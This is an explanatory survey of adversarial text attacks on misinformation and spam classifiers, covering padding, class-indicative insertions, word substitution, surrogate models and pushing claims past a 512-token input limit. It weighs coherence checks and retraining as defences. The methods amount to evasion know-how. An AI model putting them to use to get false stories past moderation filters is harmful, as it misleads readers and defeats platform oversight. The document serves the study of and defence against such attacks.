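# Adversarial text perturbations against misinformation classifiers, and defences based on coherence

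## Misinformation classifiers and what counts as an attack on them

A misinformation classifier, also called a fake news detector, is a program that labels a piece of text (a news article, a social media post, a single claim) as credible or not credible. Large platforms run such programs because nobody can read everything their users post. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, describe classifiers that filter posts before human moderators review them and classifiers that act on their own. In both cases, an author whose posts keep disappearing has a reason to try other versions until one gets through.

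Some attackers change the existing words. Others leave the false claim unchanged and add text around it, such as unrelated sentences, passages that resemble ordinary news, or planted reader comments. These additions can change the classifier's label even though the claim is still false. The added text often fits poorly with the rest of the article, so some proposed defences measure coherence, meaning how well the parts of a text belong together.

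### From text to label

Take a short invented article:

> Brackwater's reservoir is poisoned and the mayor knows it. An insider said on Monday that lead has been at forty times the legal limit since March. Watch the video before they take it down.

In the example the reservoir is clean and every test confirms it, so the correct label is "not credible".

The classifier cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Brackwater" might become "brack" and "water"), and converts them into numbers. It uses these numbers to compute a score s(x) between 0 and 1, the likelihood it assigns to text x being not credible. If s(x) is above a threshold t, usually 0.5, the classifier labels the text 1, not credible; otherwise it labels it 0. If the Brackwater story scores 0.90, for example, the classifier flags it.

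Different models compute the score in different ways. The simplest kind, bag-of-words models, count each word and ignore word order. They usually scale up the counts of words that few documents contain (TF-IDF), then multiply each count by a weight learned from labelled examples. In the common version, logistic regression, the products add up to a total z, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With made-up weights, and each word counting once, the total for the Brackwater story might start at 0.4, gain 0.9 for "insider", 0.8 for "watch" and 1.0 for "video", and lose 0.6 for "said" and 0.3 for "Monday". That gives z = 2.2 and a score of 0.90. The words that carry the claim, "lead", "reservoir" and "limit", contribute almost nothing because their weights are near zero in this example.

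A recurrent network processes tokens in sequence and updates a running summary at each step, so its output depends on their order. The BiLSTM, a common variant, does this in both directions. A BERT-type encoder represents each token in the context of all the others. The builder of the classifier takes an encoder already trained on a large body of general text and adjusts ("fine-tunes") it on labelled articles. The builder can fine-tune a large language model, which is trained to continue text, in the same way, or simply ask it for a verdict.

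Przybyła and colleagues trained at least one model from each of the three neural families to recognise articles from hyperpartisan outlets. Their BiLSTM reached an F1 score of 0.71, BERT 0.75, and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model 0.78 and 0.76. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad articles caught with the share of alarms that are right.) These models are old now, but the much larger Gemma models gained little over BERT on this task. Many neural classifiers also have a fixed input length, 512 tokens for that BiLSTM, and text beyond that limit does not affect the classifier's score.

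### Wording and evidence

The Brackwater score was based entirely on wording. Przybyła and colleagues say a credibility system can also use the truth of the individual claims and the social context, such as who shares the story.

A system that checks claims works differently. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, which picks out a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and sometimes produces a justification. For Brackwater, it would extract the sentence about lead and retrieve the water tests, which refute it. Adding an unrelated paragraph would not change the water tests, though it might make the claim harder to pick out. An attacker can instead plant false evidence where the system will retrieve it. Liu and colleagues treat fake news detection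 as a related but distinct task and leave it out of their survey.

A classifier given only the wording of articles learns whatever separates the real ones from the fake ones in its training data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) treats each article as a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's signature of style and formatting (not the score s above) and c is the content that bears on truth. If the real articles all come from one set of publishers and the fake ones from another, a rule based on s and a rule based on c fit the training data equally well. Training settles on the rule based on s because style is far easier to extract than content that bears on truth.

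Verma tested this on ISOT, a widely used corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing it, along with duplicates and the topic field, only lowered F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the thousand most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926. The strongest remaining signs of a real article were words typical of newswire copy, such as "said" and weekday names, while the strongest signs of a fake one were words typical of web pages, such as "video" and "watch".

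The same models were then tested on LIAR, a collection of short political statements from a different source. Their scores for ranking fake items above real ones fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none did better than always answering "real". DistilBERT, a small BERT-type encoder, failed along with the simpler models. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Length may explain part of the drop, since LIAR's statements are about 18 words long and ISOT's articles about 400, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

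An older experiment varied the truth of news articles while keeping their style fixed. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, inverted statements in *New York Times* articles by adding and deleting negations. They fine-tuned Grover, then a leading detector, on examples of this manipulation. It was right 53% of the time with two edits per article, barely above chance, and 65% of the time with six or ten.

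Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, found something similar with a BERT classifier that scored 98.8% on a corpus of election-year news. When they negated sentences with a script, the label changed in 0.3% of cases. The script is crude and some negations will have missed the main claim, but a classifier that tracked the facts should have changed its label far more often. Their second classifier, trained on LIAR, changed its label 15.5% of the time. However, its original accuracy was only 57.5%, about the same as always answering "real" on that dataset, so we can conclude little from those changes.

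Schuster and colleagues grant that style has helped to catch human-written deception, since people tend to write differently when they lie. But style is only correlated with truth, and an author can deliberately break the correlation.

### What the training labels mean

Four datasets recur in this literature, and "fake" means something different in each. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, whose six grades of truthfulness come from editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Most later studies merge the six grades into two. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two datasets known as PolitiFact and GossipCop, which include the tweets and replies each story received.

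| Dataset | One item | "Fake" | "Real" | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | a statement of about 18 words | rated pants on fire, false or barely true | rated half true, mostly true or true | 12,836 in all |
| ISOT | a news article | from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged | from Reuters | 23,481 fake, 21,417 real |
| PolitiFact | a political news article | PolitiFact judged it fake | PolitiFact judged it real | 432 fake, 624 real |
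| GossipCop | an entertainment story | the site GossipCop scored it below 5 out of 10 | E! Online published it | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real |

The labels in LIAR and PolitiFact are based on an assessment of each item. ISOT's labels are based on the publisher, as is the "real" label in GossipCop, where every article from E! Online counts as true. Much of a classifier's high score on ISOT or GossipCop may therefore come from recognising publishers' house styles.

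Verma found that ISOT's two classes share no topic categories, and a classifier given only the topic field scored a perfect 1.000. *FakeSwarm* (2023) states that the categories overlap and so do not reveal the class, but the category names it lists support Verma's finding. Some of the PolitiFact and GossipCop texts may not be the ones that the fact-checkers judged, because when Shu and colleagues could not find the original page, they sometimes used the closest match from a web search.

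LIAR is the hardest of the four for classifiers that use only the text. Wang's best text-only model picked the correct one of six grades 27% of the time, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common grade.

### When a changed output counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier's output changes but the correct label stays the same.

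Suppose the writer of the Brackwater story adds a paragraph about the town library's new opening hours, and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.42, which changes the label to "credible". The reservoir is still clean and the article still says it is poisoned, so both conditions hold. Suppose instead that the writer revises the story to report the clean test results. The label also changes to "credible", but it is now correct, so this is not an attack. Flores and Hao's negations show the opposite problem, because the facts changed and the output mostly did not. That is a serious defect in a classifier, but it is different from vulnerability to attack.

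Adding the library paragraph is an insertion attack, which adds text without changing the original wording. It is also padding, because the paragraph is irrelevant to the claim.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples in its guide to attacks on machine learning as inputs that resemble the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but change the prediction. Insertion doesn't fit this definition well. The library paragraph could double the length of the article, making it very different by a count of changed characters, even though the claim and its truth stay the same.

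Even so, adding text can change the correct label. The Brackwater story would become a correction if a final sentence said that the insider had withdrawn the figures. Reasonable people might also disagree about how to label a long article that is accurate except for one false sentence.

Edits to existing words raise the same question. In one case from Przybyła and colleagues, a BiLSTM classified a sentence about the "hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attacking program tried 26 variants and found that replacing the opening word "Despite" with "Given" changed the classification to non-propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. The swap arguably reverses the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase remains, so the correct label is still propaganda.

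### What the attacker wants, knows and can try

All of this happens after training. NIST calls it evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

Attackers usually try to pass false news off as real. Przybyła and colleagues call an attack targeted when it starts from non-credible text that the classifier had correctly flagged, and untargeted when any change of output counts. An attack can also aim to get real news flagged. Someone who wants to bury an accurate report cannot edit it, but they can post a comment on it if the classifier also uses reader comments as input.

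Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, and can calculate which words push the score up or down. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box ones as mainly a test of the worst case. Przybyła and colleagues think both are unrealistic for a platform's filter, because the parameters are secret but much else is easy to guess, since most builders use the same few model types and public datasets. They instead assume a grey-box attacker, who knows the general design and the training data and receives the score along with the label. The score helps a great deal because the attacker can use it to tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding, which the label alone doesn't reveal. An adaptive attacker also knows what defence is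 in place and shapes the text to pass it.

Attackers also have a query budget, which is the number of versions they can submit before someone notices. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, BERT-ATTACK, a program that replaces words, used an average of 76 queries for a single sentence and 910 for a news article. A social media platform would soon suspend an account that posted 910 versions of the same story.

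Batool, Canino and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, describe the standard way round this. The attacker trains a surrogate (a stand-in classifier) on texts from public fact-checking sites or similar sources. They alter the article on their own computer until the surrogate misclassifies it, then submit it to the real target. The attack depends on the two models making the same errors, which seems most likely when both have learned the same cues. In Batool and colleagues' experiment, the surrogates were simple models and the target was a neural network that encoded words differently. However, both used data from LIAR, and a real attacker may have no data so close to the target's.

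### Counting successes and errors

Suppose a classifier receives 100 fake articles and 100 real ones, and flags 90 of the fakes and 5 of the real articles. Its recall, the share of fakes it flags, is 90/100, or 0.90. The 5 flagged real articles are false positives, so its false positive rate is 5/100, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake, is 90/95, or about 0.95. Its F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.92.

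Now an attacker adds text to the fakes. The classifier had already missed ten of them, so the attacker works on the 90 it caught, and 36 of those change to "credible". The attack success rate is 36/90 = 40%, and recall drops from 0.90 to 0.54. In their untargeted tests, Przybyła and colleagues instead count changed decisions as a share of all test cases, including those the classifier had wrong from the start, so percentages from different papers are not always directly comparable.

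False positives matter more on a real platform, where the share of fake articles is likely to be much smaller than the half in this example. With 100 fakes among 10,000 articles, the same classifier would still catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 495 real ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. Any defence that flags suspicious additions has the same problem, since most of the articles it examines will come from honest authors who sometimes wander off the subject.

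## How added text changes a classifier's score

In the Brackwater example, adding a paragraph about the library's opening hours lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.42. Perhaps the paragraph has this effect because it is unrelated to the reservoir, so suspicious wording makes up a smaller share of the article. Or it may read like routine local news, which the classifier associates with real articles. A defender needs to know which explanation is right, because removing off-topic sentences would stop an attack that depends on unrelated text, but an attack that depends on resembling routine news could work just as well with sentences about the reservoir.

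Much depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different parts of the text.

### Scores that add up

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier long popular in spam filters, adds up the evidence word by word. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the words of an article. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the article is fake are

P(fake | x₁…xₙ) / P(real | x₁…xₙ) = [P(fake) / P(real)] × [P(x₁…xₙ | fake) / P(x₁…xₙ | real)]

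The model then assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of each other. This is false ("prime" makes "minister" more likely), but it turns the last ratio into a product with one factor per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = b + w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)

Here b is log [P(fake) / P(real)], which depends only on how common fake articles are in the training data. The weight of a word is w(x) = log [P(x | fake) / P(x | real)]. If a word makes up 100 of every million words in the fake training articles and 300 of every million in the real ones, its weight is log(100/300), or about −1.1. A word equally common in both has a weight of log 1, or 0. Developers usually add a small constant to every count, because otherwise a word that never occurs in one class would have an infinite weight.

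Logistic regression, which produced the Brackwater score, has the same form, but it fits all the weights together to predict the labels instead of computing each one from word counts.

A word affects this sum only through its weight, regardless of its position or its relevance to the rest of the article. Adding a thousand words of weight 0 would leave the score at 0.90. For the library paragraph to lower the Brackwater total from 2.2 to −0.32 (a score of 0.42), the weights of its words must add up to −2.52. "Library" and "hours" probably contribute little, so most of that would have to come from words typical of routine reporting. The same opening hours written in the chatty style of a web page might raise the score. An on-topic sentence about the reservoir would lower it as well as the library paragraph does if it used the right reporting words.

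Padding works against an additive classifier only if it is class-indicative, meaning that the classifier associates the padding's words or style with one label, whatever the subject.

### Tests on spam filters

Spam filters are also text classifiers, with different labels, and spammers were adding innocent words to their messages long before anyone studied this tactic in fake news. In 2002 Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filters, argued that neutral words would not be enough and that spammers would need words unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes this prediction and reviews the experiments that followed.

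The most thorough of these studies is *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteers who used the email service Hotmail, then tested both on 10,000 later messages from other users. They set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. This rate is high, but it partly reflects mistakes in the users' labels. The filters were easier to attack at 5%, presumably because the higher threshold meant that added words didn't have to lower a spam message's score as far.

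To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of words whose weights add up to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The table gives the number of words needed.

| How the attacker chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
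| The most common words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By querying the filter, taking the first words that work | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| By querying the filter, looking for the strongest words | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers already did this that the average dictionary word had become a slight sign of spam. Common words helped the attacker, but only in quantities that would swamp the message. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better, because comparing the two frequencies approximates the ratio inside the naive Bayes weight. The choice of list still mattered. The 112 words came from a list based on Reuters news articles, and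 an attacker would have needed 735 words from the same list to get past logistic regression. The figures for attacks without queries are extrapolations from typical word weights, not counts of messages that got through.

An attacker with access to the filter could do better by finding a message barely classified as spam and testing which single words, when added, got it through. Logistic regression was easier to fool this way than naive Bayes, even though it missed 31% less spam without an attack. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a few well-chosen words could outweigh the rest of the message. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but logistic regression was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

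Two smaller studies complicate the result for random words. In Graham-Cumming's own test, which added random words to a short spam message, 0.04% of the modified messages were delivered. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also started from one short spam message and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the variants as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 random dictionary words, it accepted none but was unsure about 978, and with 400 it accepted 858. A second filter, CRM114, accepted none in either case.

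So random text can work on some filters. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in the training mail or in how the filters compute their scores might explain the disagreement. Critics objected that their test messages had almost no header information, which most filters rely on heavily. Even on SpamBayes, though, common words had the same effect as random text with only about a quarter as many words, which fits the idea that the words' weights matter more than their irrelevance.

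### Why retraining helped

Lowd and Meek tried retraining the filters as a defence. They split the test messages into two halves of 5,000. In the first half, they added words to each spam message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 effective ones, until it passed the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They then retrained the filters on the old data plus several copies of this half, with the correct labels, and attacked the second half in the same way.

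Before retraining, the attack made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and made logistic regression block over 99% less. After retraining, each filter blocked within 1.4% of its original amount of spam, with or without the attack.

This is because P(x | spam) in the formula rises when spammers use an innocent word heavily and the filter's builder labels those messages as spam. The word's weight then moves towards zero or above it. In the earlier example, a word with a weight of −1.1 becomes neutral once it is as common in the bad class as in the good one.

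The test was easy, however, because both halves contained words from the same list, so it did not measure how the retrained filter would cope with a new list. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies by checking performance on test data, which tends to inflate the result. They acknowledge that the defence depends on a filter's builder being able to retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

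Retraining can also make a filter flag legitimate messages as spam. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because ordinary words counted against legitimate messages. A misinformation classifier retrained on fake articles full of newswire vocabulary could similarly flag honest articles, which contain that vocabulary too.

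Lowd and Meek also considered detecting the added words directly, since a bare list of unrelated words is easy to spot. They concluded that an attacker could evade this by finding or generating ordinary paragraphs that contain many of the same words.

### Scores that average

Adding neutral text can change an article's score if the classifier scores each sentence separately and takes the mean. Suppose an article has ten sentences that score +1 each, and an attacker adds m sentences that score 0. The mean falls from 1 to 10/(10 + m). This fall is called dilution.

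With a threshold of 0.4, the attack succeeds once m exceeds 15, because the average at m = 15 is 10/25, which is exactly 0.4. With a threshold of 0, it never succeeds, because the average approaches 0 but never reaches it. If each added sentence instead scores −0.5, the average is (10 − 0.5m)/(10 + m), which falls below 0.4 with seven added sentences and below 0 once m exceeds 20.

| Sentences added | Average if each scores 0 | Average if each scores −0.5 |
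|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Adding irrelevant text can therefore defeat an averaging classifier, even if the text does not resemble real news, provided the threshold is above the score of neutral text. If the added text resembles real news, less of it is needed, and it can also defeat classifiers with thresholds too low for neutral text to work.

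Some word-counting classifiers contain a similar mechanism. In the models that Verma trained on ISOT, each article is a list of word values x, and the program divides the list by its overall size ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared values. This stops long articles from scoring higher simply because they contain more words. The total becomes

z = b + (w · x)/‖x‖

where w · x is the usual weighted sum. Neutral words leave w · x unchanged but increase ‖x‖, so z moves towards the constant b.

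Suppose ten distinct words of equal value contribute 1.5 in total and b is −1. Then z is 0.5 and the classifier flags the article. Adding thirty neutral words of the same value doubles ‖x‖, from √10 to √40 times that value. The contribution drops to 0.75, z becomes −0.25, and the label changes to "credible". If b were positive, no amount of neutral text could change the label. The padding must also use words that the program counts. Verma's program discards common function words and any word found in fewer than five training documents, so adding those would have no effect. These results follow from the formula; Verma did not test padding.

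### Neural models

A BERT-type encoder produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and these must be reduced to one vector, a step called pooling, before the article can be scored. Some classifiers average the token vectors, which makes dilution possible. Taking the maximum over parts of the text is one way to avoid this. Many other classifiers use the vector of a marker at the start of the text, which combines information from the rest of the text through attention.

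In attention, the network computes a relevance value eᵢ for each token and gives that token a share of exp(eᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(eⱼ) over all tokens. The shares always add up to 1, so every added token reduces the shares of the others. In an article with 20 suspicious tokens of relevance 2 and 80 other tokens of relevance 0, the suspicious tokens get 65% of the attention. If the attacker adds 300 tokens of relevance 0, the suspicious tokens' share drops to 28%. If the suspicious tokens had a relevance of 5, their share would only fall from 97% to 89%. Added text can therefore dilute attention to the suspicious tokens, but how much depends on how strongly the network has learned to favour them over other tokens.

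Real encoders repeat this step over many layers, so an added sentence can also change how the network represents the original claim. This cannot happen in a word-counting model. In principle, the encoder could also detect that two passages do not belong together, but whether it uses this to choose the label depends on its training.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured how added text affects Laya, a small public encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. The tasks included judging whether a message was positive and how urgent it was, but not whether news was true. They took short passages with known answers and surrounded them with filler unrelated to the question. The input limit was high enough that nothing was cut off.

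| Filler | Accuracy with none | With 100 tokens | With 300 tokens | With 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic sentences | 79% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| Office notices | 79% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Passages from the other tasks | 79% | 48% | 46% | 42% |

Even neutral filler seriously reduced performance. Most of the loss came with the first 100 to 300 tokens, whereas simple averaging would have predicted a continuing decline. The most harmful filler resembled the text the model normally has to judge, such as a complaint or a fault report, but did not answer the question.

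Khan and T also tested filler that pointed towards a wrong answer. They took clearly positive or negative passages and added neutral ones from the same sentiment task, which the model should label "neutral" on their own. With 300 tokens of filler, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. The same filler reduced the accuracy of a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned on short examples from 100% to 45%.

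These results come from one model and synthetic documents labelled by another AI model. They make it likely that both irrelevance and resemblance matter for neural misinformation classifiers, but we can't estimate how much from them.

### Position and the input limit

Because many neural classifiers have a fixed input length, it matters where an attacker puts the added text. According to *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023), the usual practice is to keep the beginning of a long text up to the limit and discard the rest.

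Cutting off text at the token limit does little harm when classifying honest news, because journalists put the main points first. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) found that a classifier of news documents given only the beginning came within 0.01 of its full-text F1, while the middle and the end were less useful. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), raising the limit from 512 tokens to 1,024 or 2,048 made no significant difference to sorting texts by policy topic. Developers who test only on ordinary articles therefore have little reason to worry about the limit.

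An attacker can put the claim anywhere in a text. Khan and T estimate that English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a limit of 512 tokens is reached after about 390 words. If the Brackwater story came after 400 words of genuine council news, the classifier would receive only the council news and could reasonably label it "credible", even though that label would be wrong for the full text that readers get.

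Khan and T measured how abruptly accuracy drops at the limit, using a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned on long documents with a 512-token limit. Accuracy was 75% when the decisive passage began 400 tokens into the document, but 28%, about the same as guessing, when it began at 500 tokens. The released version's average confidence was 0.57 whether the passage was present or missing, so a platform could not rely on low confidence to reveal the problem.

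Position affected accuracy even when the whole document fitted. The released version scored 60% when the decisive passage came first and 38% when 100 tokens of neutral text (office notices) preceded it. Adding more neutral text after the passage did not lower accuracy further, but later text could override earlier text when it supported a different answer. When two such conflicting passages were adjacent in the sentiment task, the model gave the later one's answer 68% of the time.

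*Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) points out that the key information is not always in the first 512 tokens, and proposes adding up to 512 more, either from sentences that a ranking program selects or from random ones. This would make it harder to use padding to push a claim beyond the text the classifier reads. However, a program that ranks sentences by how typical they are of the document might well select the padding if it makes up most of the document.

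### Length as a cue

Adding text also makes an article longer, and a classifier may have learned to associate length with one of the labels. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines an Urdu dataset in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A neural classifier trained on it labelled 99.7% of a second Urdu dataset as fake, although half of those articles were real. Real and fake articles in the second dataset both average 160 to 170 words, so Haroon concludes that the classifier had learned to treat long articles as fake.

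The evidence for this is weak. When Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to 50 words and retrained the classifier, its F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so it did not need length to do well there. He did not test the retrained classifier on the second dataset, which would have been a more direct test. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and sources. In addition, the reported macro F1 of 0.005 (an average over the two classes) is incompatible with the reported accuracy of 0.501. A classifier that labels nearly everything fake in a balanced dataset has a macro F1 of about 0.33, so 0.005 is probably the F1 for the "real" class alone.

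In other data, fake articles are shorter than true ones. *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) reports an average of 491 words for fake articles and 739 for true ones, although the medians, 424 and 461, are much closer. Padding a fake article would make it look more like real news in that dataset but less like it in the Urdu one, so an attacker who relies on length alone needs to know something about the training data. Length can also be a weak cue. In an experiment by Schuster and colleagues on true and false machine-written additions to articles, a simple classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label.

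### Tests on news classifiers

*SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, gives evidence that style alone can change a misinformation classifier's labels. The review rebuilt a published neural classifier and tested it on 100 articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times*, after altering half of them. The classifier could not tell altered articles from unaltered ones (its accuracy was about 50%), but it labelled Reuters articles true much less often than *Times* articles. One would expect the opposite from a classifier trained on ISOT, where every real article comes from Reuters. An attacker who imitates real news has to imitate the kind that the particular classifier tends to label real.

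Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) tested added text directly in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*. They collected about 158,500 articles that 48 US political news sources published over 40 weeks of 2018, and labelled each article mainstream, unreliable or biased according to its source. Their classifiers combined many decision trees and used features such as punctuation, parts of speech, emotional words and sentence length. From April onwards, the researchers added sentences from mainstream articles to articles that some of the unreliable or biased sources published in the same week. They added between 10% and 150% of the original number of sentences, and the larger amounts simulated text that a publisher hides from its readers.

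Classifiers trained once in February became worse at separating the groups as the amount of copied text and the number of participating sources grew. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since even without an attack the ranking accuracy of the classifier for unreliable news fell from 0.94 to 0.87 over 38 weeks (0.5 is chance). Classifiers retrained every week also got worse when the attack began but recovered within weeks. Horne and colleagues infer that signs of unreliable news, such as highly emotional writing, matter more to the classifier than signs of mainstream news. Copied sentences do not remove the emotional ones, so a retrained classifier can still find them.

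The recovery depended on fresh, correctly labelled articles from the attackers. When sources instead blocked the collection of their articles, performance held up for eight weeks, which was how far back the training data went, and then fell sharply. The features may also have made the classifiers unusually resistant, because 97 of the 197 came from the headline, which sentences added to the body don't change.

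The added sentences in this experiment came from randomly chosen mainstream articles, so they were always typical of mainstream news and usually unrelated to the article they were added to. Either property could explain the drop in performance. Separating their effects would require adding equal amounts of neutral text and mainstream text to the same articles, and comparing both with on-topic sentences in a mainstream style.

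## Inserted passages, trigger phrases and reader comments

An attacker can choose separately whether an added sentence is on the article's topic and whether it is class-indicative. Here are four sentences that someone might add to the Brackwater story:

| | Class-indicative (typical of real news) | Not class-indicative |
|---|---|---|
| **On topic** | Engineers said on Monday that they had inspected the reservoir's pumps. | The reservoir is long and narrow, with pine trees along one side. |
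| **Off topic** | The library said on Monday that it would open an hour earlier. | Peel the potatoes, then boil them until soft. |

Suppose "said" and "Monday" have the made-up weights from the original example, −0.6 and −0.3, and the other words in the table have a weight of 0. Each sentence in the left-hand column lowers the story's total by 0.9. Adding any three of them, whether they are about the reservoir or the library, lowers the total from 2.2 to −0.5 and the score from 0.90 to 0.38, which changes the label to "credible". Sentences from the right-hand column leave the score at 0.90, although they could lower it in a classifier that averages the weights instead of adding them.

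A coherence check compares the added sentence with the rest of the article. It might catch the sentences about the library and the potatoes, but it should pass the ones about the pumps and the pine trees. The pine tree sentence does no harm to an additive classifier, but the pump sentence is a problem because it lowers the score and fits the story.

The usefulness of a coherence defence therefore depends on how much the attack success rate drops when attackers must add on-topic sentences, like the one about the pumps, instead of any text they choose. The comparison uses the same classifier and the same amount of added text. If the drop is large, a coherence check forces attackers into a much weaker attack, but if it is close to zero, the check stops only careless attackers.

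Both properties are matters of degree. Any reader can judge whether a sentence is about the reservoir, but whether it is class-indicative depends on the classifier and can change when someone retrains it.

### When an addition changes the correct label

An insertion counts as an attack only if the correct label stays the same. This is easy to check for a single statement, which Flores and Hao treat as fake if it is factually incorrect. It is harder to check for an article, which contains many statements, because some additions change the article's overall message.

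Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, also require an altered text to keep its "utility", meaning that its meaning survives and people can still classify it without much effort. Their example is a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still advertise something. Similarly, the altered Brackwater story must still convey to readers the claim that the water is poisoned.

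Ending a false story with "The mayor denies this" doesn't change its correct label from "not credible", because false stories often include a denial and the article still asserts the claim. A retraction does change the correct label, but only if readers see it. If it were in white type on a white background, the classifier would process it but readers wouldn't see it, so the correct label would still be "not credible" if the label is meant to judge what readers are told.

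It is harder to decide how a satire notice should affect the label. The sentence about lead is false with or without the notice, so a scheme that labels statements by their truth would keep the label. A scheme meant to catch deception might exempt real satire, but a publisher could put the same notice in small print under a story it wants people to believe. The correct label then depends on how visible the notice is and how readers interpret it, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone.

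If someone puts the claim about lead into an otherwise accurate 40-sentence report on council business, whether the label should change depends on what it describes. If one serious falsehood is enough to make an article not credible, the label still applies. If the label describes the article as a whole, many people would call the article mostly true. Most studies that use LIAR already count a half-true statement as "real".

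One way to deal with these cases is to write down the claim before the attack and then ask people who have read the full altered text whether it still presents that claim as true. The retraction fails this test and the mayor's denial passes. The long council report also passes, as long as readers notice the sentence about lead. If they don't, the attacker has fooled the classifier but misinformed few people.

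Labels based on an article's publisher don't reflect whether inserted text changes the article's accuracy. In the experiment by Horne and colleagues, an article from an unreliable source kept the label "unreliable" however many mainstream sentences it contained, even if those sentences made it mostly accurate.

### Writing sentences that carry the right words

Liang and colleagues mainly attacked a neural network that reads text character by character and sorts short encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as company, building and film. They also attacked a word-based network that classified reviews and opinions. They did not study fake news, but their method is a clear example of how an attacker can fit words that indicate a particular class into text that makes sense.

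Liang and colleagues first looked for words that the network associates with the category the attacker wants. For each training text, they computed how strongly the network's error would respond to a small change in each character, and kept the 50 characters with the largest response. They called a word "hot" if it contained at least three of these characters, and joined neighbouring hot words into phrases. The most frequent phrases in each category served as material for insertions. For buildings, the most frequent was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences. They ran the same calculation on the text under attack to find the phrases that mattered most to its current label, and used these to decide where to insert the new words.

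Without access to the network's internals, they replaced each word in turn with blank spaces and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. In an entry about a television series, blanking out "television" lowered the network's confidence in the correct category, film, by 42.2 percentage points. About 80% of the insertion phrases found this way matched those from the first method. This second method still needed the training texts and the network's confidence scores.

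Some successful insertions were small. When Liang and colleagues described a Ugandan stock exchange as "historic", the network's answer changed from "company" (99.7% confidence) to "building" (88.6%). In an entry about a South Korean band's record, they added a true description of the record label, taken from Wikipedia, and the answer changed from "album" to "company". For an entry about a light aircraft, they invented an appearance in a romantic film, and the answer changed from "means of transportation" to "film". They kept an invented fact only if a web search turned up nothing to disprove it.

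Invented facts can help an attacker pass false news off as real, because the article is false with or without them. An attacker cannot use them to get real news flagged, at least under a strict definition of an attack, because adding one makes a true article partly false, and flagging it may then be correct.

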